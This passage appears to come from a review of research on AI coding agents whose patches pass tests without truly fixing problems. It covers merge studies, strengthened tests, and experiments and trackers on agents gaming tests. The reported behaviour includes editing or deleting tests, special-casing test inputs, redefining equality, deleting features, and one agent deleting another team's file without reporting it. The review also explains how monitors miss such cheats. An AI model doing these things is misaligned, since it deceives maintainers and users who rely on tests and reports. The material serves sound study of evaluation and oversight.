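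Five data points are too few to support that conclusion, because with so little data this method tends to favour the line with the fewest parameters to estimate. The five models also include both flagship and mid-range products. The data end in September 2025, and METR's later evaluations found rapid improvement. The re-analysis does support a narrower claim, that METR's data contain no good evidence of rising merge rates during 2025.

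Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blinded review with models from 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and specified what they would require before merging. A solution scores zero if it misses any requirement the maintainer considers essential. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

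One task was to write a helper function that prints warnings and use it for every existing warning in a C++ program. For messages of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. The patch failed the maintainer's rules because a later change to where the helper sends its output would redirect only the first line of each message.

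These scores can't be compared with METR's because Cognition sells a coding agent, the tasks are private and deliberately hard, and nobody has published what share of the test-passing solutions failed on other grounds. Stronger models have also come out since June. But FrontierCode shows that the gap between working code and acceptable code persists in models newer than those METR studied.

It also includes a check that any project could copy, which runs the agent's new tests on the original, unfixed code and requires them to fail. This exposes tests that pass whether or not the bug is fixed. It does not establish that a test's expected answer is right. The volunteer's weather test would satisfy the check because the old program crashed on an empty column.

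### Wrong fixes that stronger tests expose

Maintainers' time is scarce, so other researchers have re-judged patches by writing more tests. Wang and colleagues had a language model look for tests on which an agent's patch and the human fix gave different results. It found one for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily a mistake. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were incorrect.

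In one example, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested patches from the 30 leading agents on the public ranking. They had a language model write new tests for each issue, then add more for any relevant lines that the tests did not run. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed the original tests, and wrote further tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved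 it to fifth place.

One Django task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed it without converting other types of value to text. They failed when a new test used a number as the password. The researchers inspected 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

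Running more of the code made little difference. In 190 of the 500 tasks, the first batch of new tests caught at least one patch that had passed the original tests. Adding tests for unvisited lines raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at faulty patches raised it to 251. The original tests often ran the relevant lines but did not check the results closely enough.

The number of wrong patches found depends greatly on who writes the tests. An earlier tool, UTBoost, also used a language model to add tests, and its tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Any such count can miss faults that the new tests don't reach, and can also include correct patches.

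### Right fixes that tests reject

Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that in 53 of them, their added tests required some peculiarity of the human fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to about 15%.

Some tests still seem to have been too strict. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 60 Django patches that the strengthened tests had rejected and reclassified 8 as correct, nearly all because the failing test required a detail that was not in the issue, such as the name of a helper function. An AI model then judged the other 52 and found that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases, did not require it in 32 and was unclear in 14. The strengthened tests also passed some faulty patches, since 3 of the 30 passing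 patches that were checked went wrong on some input that the human fix handles.

The figure of 32 comes from one model's judgments, which Shen and colleagues think a person should check. It also depends on a strict definition of correctness. The Django issue about passwords did not mention numbers, but a maintainer might reasonably reject a patch that fails on them. So 19.8% is probably higher than the share of patches that fail to do what the issue asks, though it may be close to the share with a fault worth fixing.

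The benchmark's original tests are also sometimes too strict. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a good fix that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the task description. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues, and the tests check all three even though the task description included only one.

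The 59.4% figure covers only these 138 suspicious tasks, not the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, whereas Brand and Denain had estimated between 5% and 10% in June 2025. By contrast, METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. METR had not chosen those patches at random, and it assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If the tests reject more good patches than METR assumed, its 24.2-point gap is somewhat too large, but the finding that maintainers accepted about four in ten passing patches would not change.

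Strict tests that reject good patches at random barely weaken a pass as evidence that a patch is good, as the calculations with Bayes' rule showed. But the rejections on a public benchmark are not random, because a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass where an equally good programmer would fail. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the issue for some tasks, presumably because the projects' code was in the training data. Remembering a fix probably helps with maintainers too, since the project has already merged it, so merge rates on new bugs could be lower than METR's.

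OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that many of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Many of the flaws again caused good work to be rejected, but tests that accepted incomplete fixes were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed lenient tests elsewhere. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

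### From the benchmark to a project's own CI

Passing a benchmark is in one way better evidence than passing CI on a live project, because someone who knew a working fix wrote the test for that bug and the agent couldn't read it. On a live project, the agent may have written the test itself. But CI often runs the whole test suite and a linter, so it would stop some patches that the benchmark accepts, including the 7.8% that Wang and colleagues caught by running the remaining test files.

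For these reasons, none of the percentages is an estimate of the false-pass rate in a particular project. The experiments also leave out agents that deliberately game the tests, and a maintainer's hypothetical decision about an old bug may differ from a real merge decision. Their strength is that they judge the same patch by two standards, which is rarely possible with ordinary project records.

About 8% of passing patches failed the rest of the existing tests, up to 20% failed tests written with the human fix in view, and METR's maintainers rejected around 60%. These figures come from different agents and projects, and the same maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, so we cannot subtract one figure from another to find the share that no test would catch. But the maintainers also wrote many objections to code that works, which a larger test suite would not address. A project that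 wants its own figure could copy METR's method on a small scale by mixing recent agent patches that passed its CI with human ones, hiding who wrote each one, and asking its maintainers which they would merge.

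## Experiments on agents that make tests pass without doing the task

A false pass can come from an honest mistake or from test gaming, which means making tests pass without doing the task they are meant to check. AI developers call this reward hacking. Both terms describe what an agent did, regardless of why.

### Forms of test gaming

The most direct way for an agent to make tests pass without doing the task is to change the tests. It can delete a failing test, mark it to be skipped, or edit the expected value to match what the code returns. These edits appear in the pull request alongside any legitimate test changes, which can make them hard to spot.

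An agent can also leave the tests alone and write code that fits only them. Suppose the weather program crashes on readings with a decimal comma, and a maintainer adds a test that reads "4,5" and expects 4.5. This code passes:

```python
def parse_reading(text):
    if text == "4,5":     # the value used in the test
        return 4.5
    return float(text)    # still crashes on "4,6"
```

An agent can also get rid of a failure by deleting the feature that causes it. If a new rainfall chart breaks one of the project's rules, removing the chart removes the violation. The tests will then fail only if one of them uses the chart, and the agent may delete that test too.

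### How training can teach it

Coding models learn partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, tests score each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. The score usually depends only on the final code, so passing the tests by special-casing their inputs gets the same score as a real fix. When the model can't yet solve a task, special-casing may be the only behaviour that training rewards.

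Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this effect in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four open models on 1,461 hard programming problems, using a test runner that submissions could exploit, and checked the results with a stricter one. All four models learned to exploit the first runner. Instructions prohibiting the tricks, used in some training runs, delayed and reduced the gaming but did not prevent it. The researchers had told the models about the tricks, either in the instructions or in earlier training documents, so the experiment shows that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to game the tests, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

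*The Verification Horizon* reports figures from a commercial developer, the Qwen team. An automated review of one Qwen model's training attempts found code fitted to the visible tests in 30% of them and tampering with the tests' expected answers in 3.7%. Attempts with either behaviour passed less often than average, perhaps because the team had already closed the easier loopholes, or because the model resorted to such behaviour when it was stuck. The team then filtered out tasks with misleading tests and monitored the model's behaviour during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by illegitimate means, including looking up the published fix, fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

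Models that can game a test when asked don't always do so unprompted. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained open models on examples of exploits and then tested the models on 13 new kinds. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

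### Tasks that an honest solution should fail

Somebody usually has to read the code to tell cheating from an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making the tests contradict the task, so that any pass counts as cheating. A language model altered the tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified in two ways. The "one-off" version of a task changes one expected value to a wrong one, and the "conflicting" version adds an assertion that contradicts an existing one. The researchers discarded any alteration that the original human fix still passed, and 349 tasks remained after this and other quality checks.

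The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. They were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Agents cheated much less on smaller, self-contained programming puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

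The 76% may overstate the problem. In a real project, the tests are often the best record of what the maintainers want, so an agent that follows a test rather than the bug report is making an understandable mistake, even if its instructions said otherwise. Most of the conflicting tasks rule out this explanation, but not all do. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, an error message should name a missing attribute instead of the property that tried to access it, and the added assertion checks for the property's name. A message that names both would pass, and many programmers would consider it an honest solution.

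Other passes were clearly cheating. One altered test from Django required the same error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 passed it by redefining equality for the error code so that it equals any string. A reviewer who looked only for edited tests would have missed this. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were easier to catch because more than 79% of their cheating on the conflicting tasks consisted of editing the tests.

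These were 2025 models. For newer ones, Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built loopholes into existing terminal and coding tasks in such a way that a program can detect their use, which removes the need for a person or another model to judge each attempt. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models longer tasks with more natural temptations, such as a verification step that an agent could skip. The lowest exploit rate was 0%, so a model can leave an available shortcut alone. On hard tasks, models also look for leaked answers, as nearly every model did that Gui (2026) tested in *Coding or Cheating?*

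Agents are also more likely to cheat when they see a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in all. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% of agents cheated with no example to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

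Models differ greatly in how readily they copy examples of cheating. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, each model saw ten passing submissions from a model trained to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Rejected pull requests usually stay readable on GitHub, so agents could copy cheating from them too. However, agents would have to find those pull requests, whereas the experiments gave models the examples.

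### The Gray Swan tracker

In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of current models. It includes a reward-hacking score, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

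Faisal's list of cheating goes beyond gaming tests to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. No test was involved, so a score of 4.1% does not mean that 4.1% of a model's pull requests contain gamed tests.

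Each variant of a scenario ran only five times, so the margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models may be partly luck. The gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be explained by luck.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. On the tracker, however, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's capability index, are both among the seven lowest scorers. Opus 5.5, at 14.1%, also scores much lower than Claude Opus 5. The two benchmarks measure different behaviour, but highly capable models evidently don't have to cheat often, and developers' training choices probably account for much of the difference. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

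### Repairs that delete the feature

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, studied agents asked to repair pull requests in copies of ten open-source projects. Each of the 30 pull requests added a small feature. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left the other five correct. Most defects broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on printing to the console in certain code or on importing web code into data-handling code. Three Claude models worked on every pull request five times.

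In one set-up, the agents had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems by themselves. In another, they had to fix the violations found by CodeAssure, a commercial checker that located each one and described what a repair should achieve. It also reported when an agent had removed a file that the pull request added. Wynter repeated the experiment with this check switched off. The table shows how many of each model's 125 runs on the defective pull requests ended with the feature removed.

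| Model | Agent alone | Checker without deletion check | Full checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Deleting a new file literally fixes any problem in it, so these agents were not necessarily disobeying their instructions. But if success had meant only that the defect was gone, Fable would have had a success rate of 80% when working alone. Its true repair rate, which counts only repairs that compiled and kept the feature, was 45%. The full checker raised the true repair rate from 45% to 93% for Fable, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet, and from 26% to 69% for Haiku.

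Agents working alone also changed the pull requests that were already correct. They left the code unchanged in only nine of 75 runs, all by Haiku. Sonnet edited the code every time. Fable edited it in 20 of its 25 runs and deleted the feature in the other five. With the checker, which reported nothing to fix, no agent changed the code. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Agents working alone were told to "fix any problems", which suggests that there are some, while agents with the checker were told to fix a list of findings and had nothing to do because the list was empty.

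The checker also caused some incomplete repairs. One pull request had broken four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them to the agent. Haiku fixed all four calls in every run without the checker, but only the reported one in four of five runs with it.

Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, which is a conflict of interest. The checker had also been configured with the kinds of rule that the planted defects broke, so a project with incomplete rules would probably benefit less. The agents could not compile code or run tests, so the experiment tested whether they satisfied a reviewer's rules rather than a test suite. The conflict of interest is less likely to have affected the figures for deletion without the checker, and they are a reason for caution about any automated check that reports only whether a complaint has gone away.

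### What reduced gaming, and what it cost

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. Performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks also fell, because the agents could no longer use the tests to learn what the code had to do. Hidden tests appear less useful for detecting cheating afterwards. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests with a language model that judged the agent's work. They found that the judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added very little.

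**Read-only tests.** Letting agents read the tests but undoing any edits before scoring restored their legitimate performance. This worked best on models such as Opus 4.1 that cheat mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop special cases like the one for "4,5". A project could do the same by running its own copies of the existing tests on every agent's pull request. A person would then have to update the tests whenever a change properly alters expected behaviour.

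**Clearer instructions.** Instructions are easy to change, but the effect varies widely by model and task. On the conflicting programming puzzles, telling GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests cut its cheating rate to 1%, from 92% under the loosest wording, with no significant loss in performance on the ordinary puzzles. Under the same instruction, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

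A larger trial used security exercises instead of software tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models increasingly severe warnings against cheating, and the average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after the warnings, so a project would need to test its warning on the model it uses.

Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The agents solved slightly fewer of the ordinary tasks, and a person has to deal with the tasks they hand back. Allowing a single submission instead of several had a smaller effect. It lowered average cheating from 38% to 33% and the average pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 83% to 80%.

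A simple program, like the one Gabor and colleagues included in their comparison, can report every edit to a test file but not whether the edit is legitimate, so a reviewer still has to read each one. Language models can do some of this reading and can also look for special cases written into the code to pass the tests. The models Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on small puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

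One task was to stop using two outdated option names in Django, but the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority. Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test, explaining that this preserved backward compatibility. The monitoring model accepted the explanation and missed the cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, stricter review by a separate agent reduced the number of cheats that got through but also rejected some genuine solutions.

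Wynter's deletion check, a narrower kind of inspection, raised the cost of each change by 13% to 42%, mostly because more agents needed a second session. It could also miss a deletion inside a file. Across all the set-ups, 21 apparent repairs in Python kept the new file but removed the behaviour it was meant to add.

### Provoked and ordinary rates

An agent given an impossible task can only fail or cheat, but most real tasks have an honest solution. Estimating how often an agent would cheat in real work therefore requires multiplying the experiment's cheating rate by the share of real tasks that present the same situation. If one task in 20 had a test that contradicted the request, and an agent gamed half of those, it would game 2.5% of its tasks overall. Nobody has a good estimate of the real share, which surely varies between projects.

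Agents cheat less when the experiment does less to provoke it. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see its neighbours' work. Only 2% of those without a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 44% of those with one. Gray Swan's scores also come from ordinary tasks, but a firm measuring cheating has reason to choose situations where cheating is possible, so even the 0.8% figure does not measure how often agents cheat in everyday programming.

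The only evidence from everyday use is user complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, and some reports received several labels. These numbers don't give a rate, because there is no count of how many tasks those users gave their agents. They also leave out incidents that nobody noticed. For example, a user whose readings never contain a decimal comma would have no reason to notice the special case for "4,5".

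## Repository studies of how well tests cover agents' changes

An agent has a reason to game a test only if its code would otherwise fail it. But in many pull requests, no test runs the changed code, so mistakes pass as easily as correct code. Several studies have measured test coverage of agents' code in real projects.

### How researchers measure diff coverage

Diff coverage is the share of a change's new executable lines that the tests run. Comments and blank lines do not count. Suppose an agent rewrites the weather program's averaging function as below, and the project's only test passes in the readings 2 and 4 and expects 3:

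```python
def column_average(readings):        # run
    if len(readings) == 0:           # run
        log_warning("empty column")  # not run
        return None                  # not run
    total = sum(readings)            # run
    return total / len(readings)     # run
```

The test runs four of the six lines, so diff coverage is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. If the pull request also adds four lines to another file and no test runs them, coverage for the whole pull request is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. A new test with an empty column as input would run the first file's two untested lines and raise whole-request coverage to 60%.

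A test that runs a function without checking its result raises coverage as much as one that checks it, but it would still pass if the function wrongly returned 0. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a real test with the same weakness. GPT-5.4 wrote it for a function that processes mail in the document archive paperless-ngx. The test set up a situation in which the program had already seen every message, and asserted that the function returned 0. The test still passed when the benchmark replaced the function's entire body with a line that returns 0.

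Low diff coverage is more informative than high diff coverage, because a line that no test runs is certainly unchecked, while a test can run a line without checking its result. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites research that found gaps of up to 51 percentage points between the share of code that mature test suites run and the share they check.

### What the tests run in agentic pull requests

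*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) measures how often pull requests add or edit a test file in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. The share that did so rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Most of the rise came from OpenAI's Codex, which opened more than two-thirds of the July pull requests. Among Codex's pull requests, the share with test changes rose from 31% in May to 58% in July. Without Codex, the overall July figure would be about 38%.

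Counting test files does not show which code the tests run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from the same dataset, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed code outside the test files, 50.4% included no test changes. Some of these probably didn't need any. Among the pull requests without test changes, 37.6% of those in Java carried a documentation label, and 11.8% of those in Python were refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does.

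To measure coverage, the researchers ran each project's whole test suite on merged pull requests. If a pull request changed any tests, they undid those changes and ran the suite again. The difference in coverage between the two runs is what the agent's test changes contributed.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
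| Pull requests in which the agent changed tests | 64 | 605 |
| Diff coverage of these without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Diff coverage of these with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of these in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| New lines in error-catching blocks that no test ran | 86.0% | 81.0% |
| New lines that raise an error that no test ran | 67.5% | 82.3% |

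In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Part of the difference between Python and Java arises because existing tests are less likely to run new code, and new features made up 60% of the Python pull requests with test changes but only about a quarter of the Java ones. But the difference remains for bug fixes alone, where existing tests ran 74.8% of the changed lines in Java and 36.4% in Python.

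The tests also missed 58.4% of the new import lines in Python. Python runs the imports at the top of a file whenever anything loads that file, so the tests probably never loaded many of the changed files. The projects may have had no tests for those files, or some tests may have failed to start on the researchers' machines. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

Agents' tests raised average coverage by 15.6 percentage points in Java and 9.6 in Python, but most pull requests with test changes did not increase coverage. In Java, this was often because existing tests already ran every changed line. In Python, 74.8% of the pull requests without an increase added new tests, but those tests ran code other than the changed lines.

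Error handling is hard to cover because a test has to cause an error, for example by supplying a file that the program can't read. The Java figure of 86.0% is based on only 43 lines, so it is imprecise. The Python figure is based on 1,356 lines. The tests also missed 63.1% of ordinary assignments in Python, so coverage there was poor in general and worst for error handling.

Measuring coverage requires building each project, and many builds failed. Dipongkor and colleagues first kept only repositories with at least ten agentic pull requests, then got 10 of 14 Java repositories and 34 of 55 Python repositories to run. The Java projects that ran had a median of 29,000 lines of code, compared with 102,000 in the full set. A more serious limitation is that the study has no human comparison group, so human contributors' changes to the same projects might have had equally low coverage.

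### Agents and people in the same projects

Milanese and colleagues made that comparison for Java. They collected 114,134 pull requests merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 repositories, each of which had at least ten agent-supported and ten human-authored pull requests. They called a pull request agent-supported if it or its commits contained traces of a coding agent. Users can hide these traces, so the human-authored group probably includes some agents' work.

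Across all the repositories, 60.1% of agent-supported and 59.4% of human-authored pull requests changed test code. The gap was wider when the researchers used a statistical model to compare changes of the same size within each repository. For a 50-line change in a typical repository, 56.4% of agent-supported pull requests changed tests, compared with 43.8% of human-authored ones. The odds (the chance of changing tests divided by the chance of not changing them) are about 1.29 and 0.78, and their ratio is the study's odds ratio of roughly 1.65.

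The combined figures don't show this because they mostly reflect where agents work, and agents do more of their work in projects that test less. Suppose that 80% of human pull requests and 90% of agent-supported ones change tests in a strict project, while the figures are 30% and 40% in a lax one. If the strict project receives 90 human pull requests and 20 agent-supported ones, and the lax project receives 10 and 80, then 75 of the 100 human pull requests change tests, compared with only 50 of the 100 agent-supported ones.

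The results also varied a lot between repositories. Agent-supported pull requests changed tests more often in 272 of the 391 and less often in 114.

Agents also did a different mix of testing work. For every 100 pull requests of the same size, about 7 to 10 more of the agent-supported ones added a test, 5 to 8 fewer modified one, and 1 to 4 fewer deleted one. Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents deleted 82 tests and added only 31 in Java pull requests where the agents' test changes could have raised coverage but did not. These counts don't show that agents delete unusually many tests, because selecting pull requests without a coverage gain favours those that deleted tests, and there are no human figures for comparison. Deleting tests rarely also has a drawback, because outdated tests can pile up if nobody removes them.

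Milanese and colleagues could compare coverage in only 95 repositories. When a pull request changed both tests and other code, the test suite ran 51.3% of the new lines if the pull request was agent-supported and 48.1% if it was human-authored. The data are compatible with agents' coverage being anywhere from about 3 points lower to 9 points higher, so the study detected no difference but did not show that coverage is equal. It also left out pull requests that changed no tests, where coverage may well be lower.

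In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the units of code they exercised, compared with 55.6% for human-written tests. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both agents and humans, so this comparison needs a larger sample.

Evidence for other languages is thinner. Milanese and colleagues cite a Python study by Alves and Teixeira in which pull requests written entirely by AI had higher diff coverage than human ones, although the study combined repositories in its statistical tests. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) measured the overall coverage of three TypeScript projects before and after commits that added tests. The average change was under a quarter of a percentage point for both AI and human authors, and neither group did better in all three projects.

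### Missing assertions and weakened tests

Banik and colleagues looked for assertions in 86,156 test-file changes from agentic pull requests. They found none, or only weak ones such as a check that a result exists, in 80.2% of the changes. This figure probably overstates the problem because they searched only the lines agents added, and a file an agent edited may already have contained good assertions. Among new test files, the share with a strong assertion ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so newer versions of these agents may differ.

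People also write tests without assertions. In Milanese and colleagues' Java projects, 6.4% of the tests that agent-supported pull requests added had no explicit oracle, compared with 10.6% of human-authored ones. Part of this difference may arise because people more often put checks in shared helper functions, which the count ignores. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which uses AIDev data, classed 11.58% of AI-written assertions as ambiguous or unclassifiable, compared with 1.46% of human-written ones. However, it also found that agents tested a wider variety of edge cases.

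Agents' tests can catch faults. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), researchers planted 1,962 small faults in the code for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents' tests caught 58.8% of them, counting only tests that were new or had missed the fault before the agent edited them.

Because agents weaken tests in experiments, Milanese and colleagues looked for signs that agents also do so in real projects. They found no difference in how often agents and people removed or rewrote assertions when modifying a test, and agents more often added or rewrote some. The clearest sign of weakening was that some tests had an oracle before the change and none afterwards. This happened to 458 (0.79%) of the tests modified in agent-supported pull requests and 1,658 (0.49%) of those in human-authored ones.

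These losses came from a few projects. The researchers estimate that agents removed oracles more often than people did in 22% of repositories. The difference was clear in seven repositories, and no repository showed a clear difference in the other direction. Some of the losses may be checks that were harmlessly moved into helper functions, which the researchers did not inspect. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

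The data can hardly settle whether agents weaken tests, because an agent can weaken one by changing only the expected result in an assertion. The study would count that edit as one assertion removed and one added, the same as for a legitimate update. It also covers only merged pull requests, so it misses any weakened test that led a maintainer to reject the change.

### Speed, a quality that tests seldom measure

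A slow program and a fast one can give the same answers, so tests that only compare answers pass on both. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or more efficient. Agents changed tests in 37% of them, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. In one of these, the agent Devin sped up a function in the scheduling software cal.com and included a test that fails if the function takes more than two seconds to process a large set of date ranges.

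The researchers re-ran 30 merged performance fixes that had changed tests, timing the old and new versions on three sizes of workload. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved performance by less than the pull request claimed, and nine (30%) brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The researchers chose fixes they could time in isolation rather than sampling at random, so the 30% is not an estimate for all agents' performance fixes.

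A Codex fix for wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. The fix was supposed to store a spectrogram's frequency data so that zooming would not recalculate it. The new code checks for stored data but never stores any, so it recalculates the frequencies each time it redraws the spectrogram from decoded audio. A test that compared the resulting picture with the correct one would pass. The repository's owner merged the fix after four minutes, with no review or comment.

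Qi and colleagues also generated new tests for the changed lines and ran them on the old and new versions of the code. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the two versions behaved differently on inputs that the pull request's tests did not cover. Not every difference is a fault, but a change meant only to improve speed should not normally alter the results.

People also neglect such tests. In an earlier study that Qi and colleagues cite, only 15% of human performance fixes came with test changes. The comparison with the agents' 37% is rough because the projects were different.

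### Whether low coverage comes from agents or projects

In Java, low coverage seems to come mainly from the projects rather than from the agents. Tests left about half of the new lines unrun whether agents or people wrote them, and within a project, agents changed tests more often than people did. Human developers had also left much of their code untested before agents arrived. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 61 Java projects. In half of those projects, fewer than a quarter of bug-fixing commits changed any tests. *Change And Cover* (Zhou, 2026) reports that even extensive test suites leave some changed lines untested.

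Agents may still lower coverage by making larger changes. In human-authored pull requests, tests ran about 61% of new lines in 10-line changes, but only 42% in 1,000-line changes. The median agent-supported pull request changed 93 lines of Java, compared with 52 for human-authored ones. The within-project comparison adjusts for size, so it excludes any effect of agents making larger changes.

The cause is less certain in Python, where coverage was much lower. The 27.0% figure mostly reflects the existing tests, which are the project's responsibility, and how much new code agents wrote. But agents can also add tests that run their new code, and most did not. People may do no better, since only 33.4% of the Python pull requests in *PR4Code* (2026), a general collection, changed a test file. That count includes pull requests with little or no code to test, so it doesn't show that agents test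 more. Nobody seems to have repeated Milanese and colleagues' within-project comparison for Python.

Maintainers can act on low coverage without knowing its cause. The tools that Dipongkor and colleagues used are free, and a project can run them in CI to list the new lines that no test ran, so reviewers can read those lines first. Requiring a minimum diff coverage for merging is riskier, because an agent can meet the requirement with tests that run every line and assert nothing.

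## Repository studies of check results, merging and later repairs

GitHub keeps a public record of which checks failed on a change, who merged it, who commented on it and which later changes repaired it. Much of the research on this record uses a single dataset, AIDev, so gaps in that dataset affect many of the findings.

### The AIDev dataset

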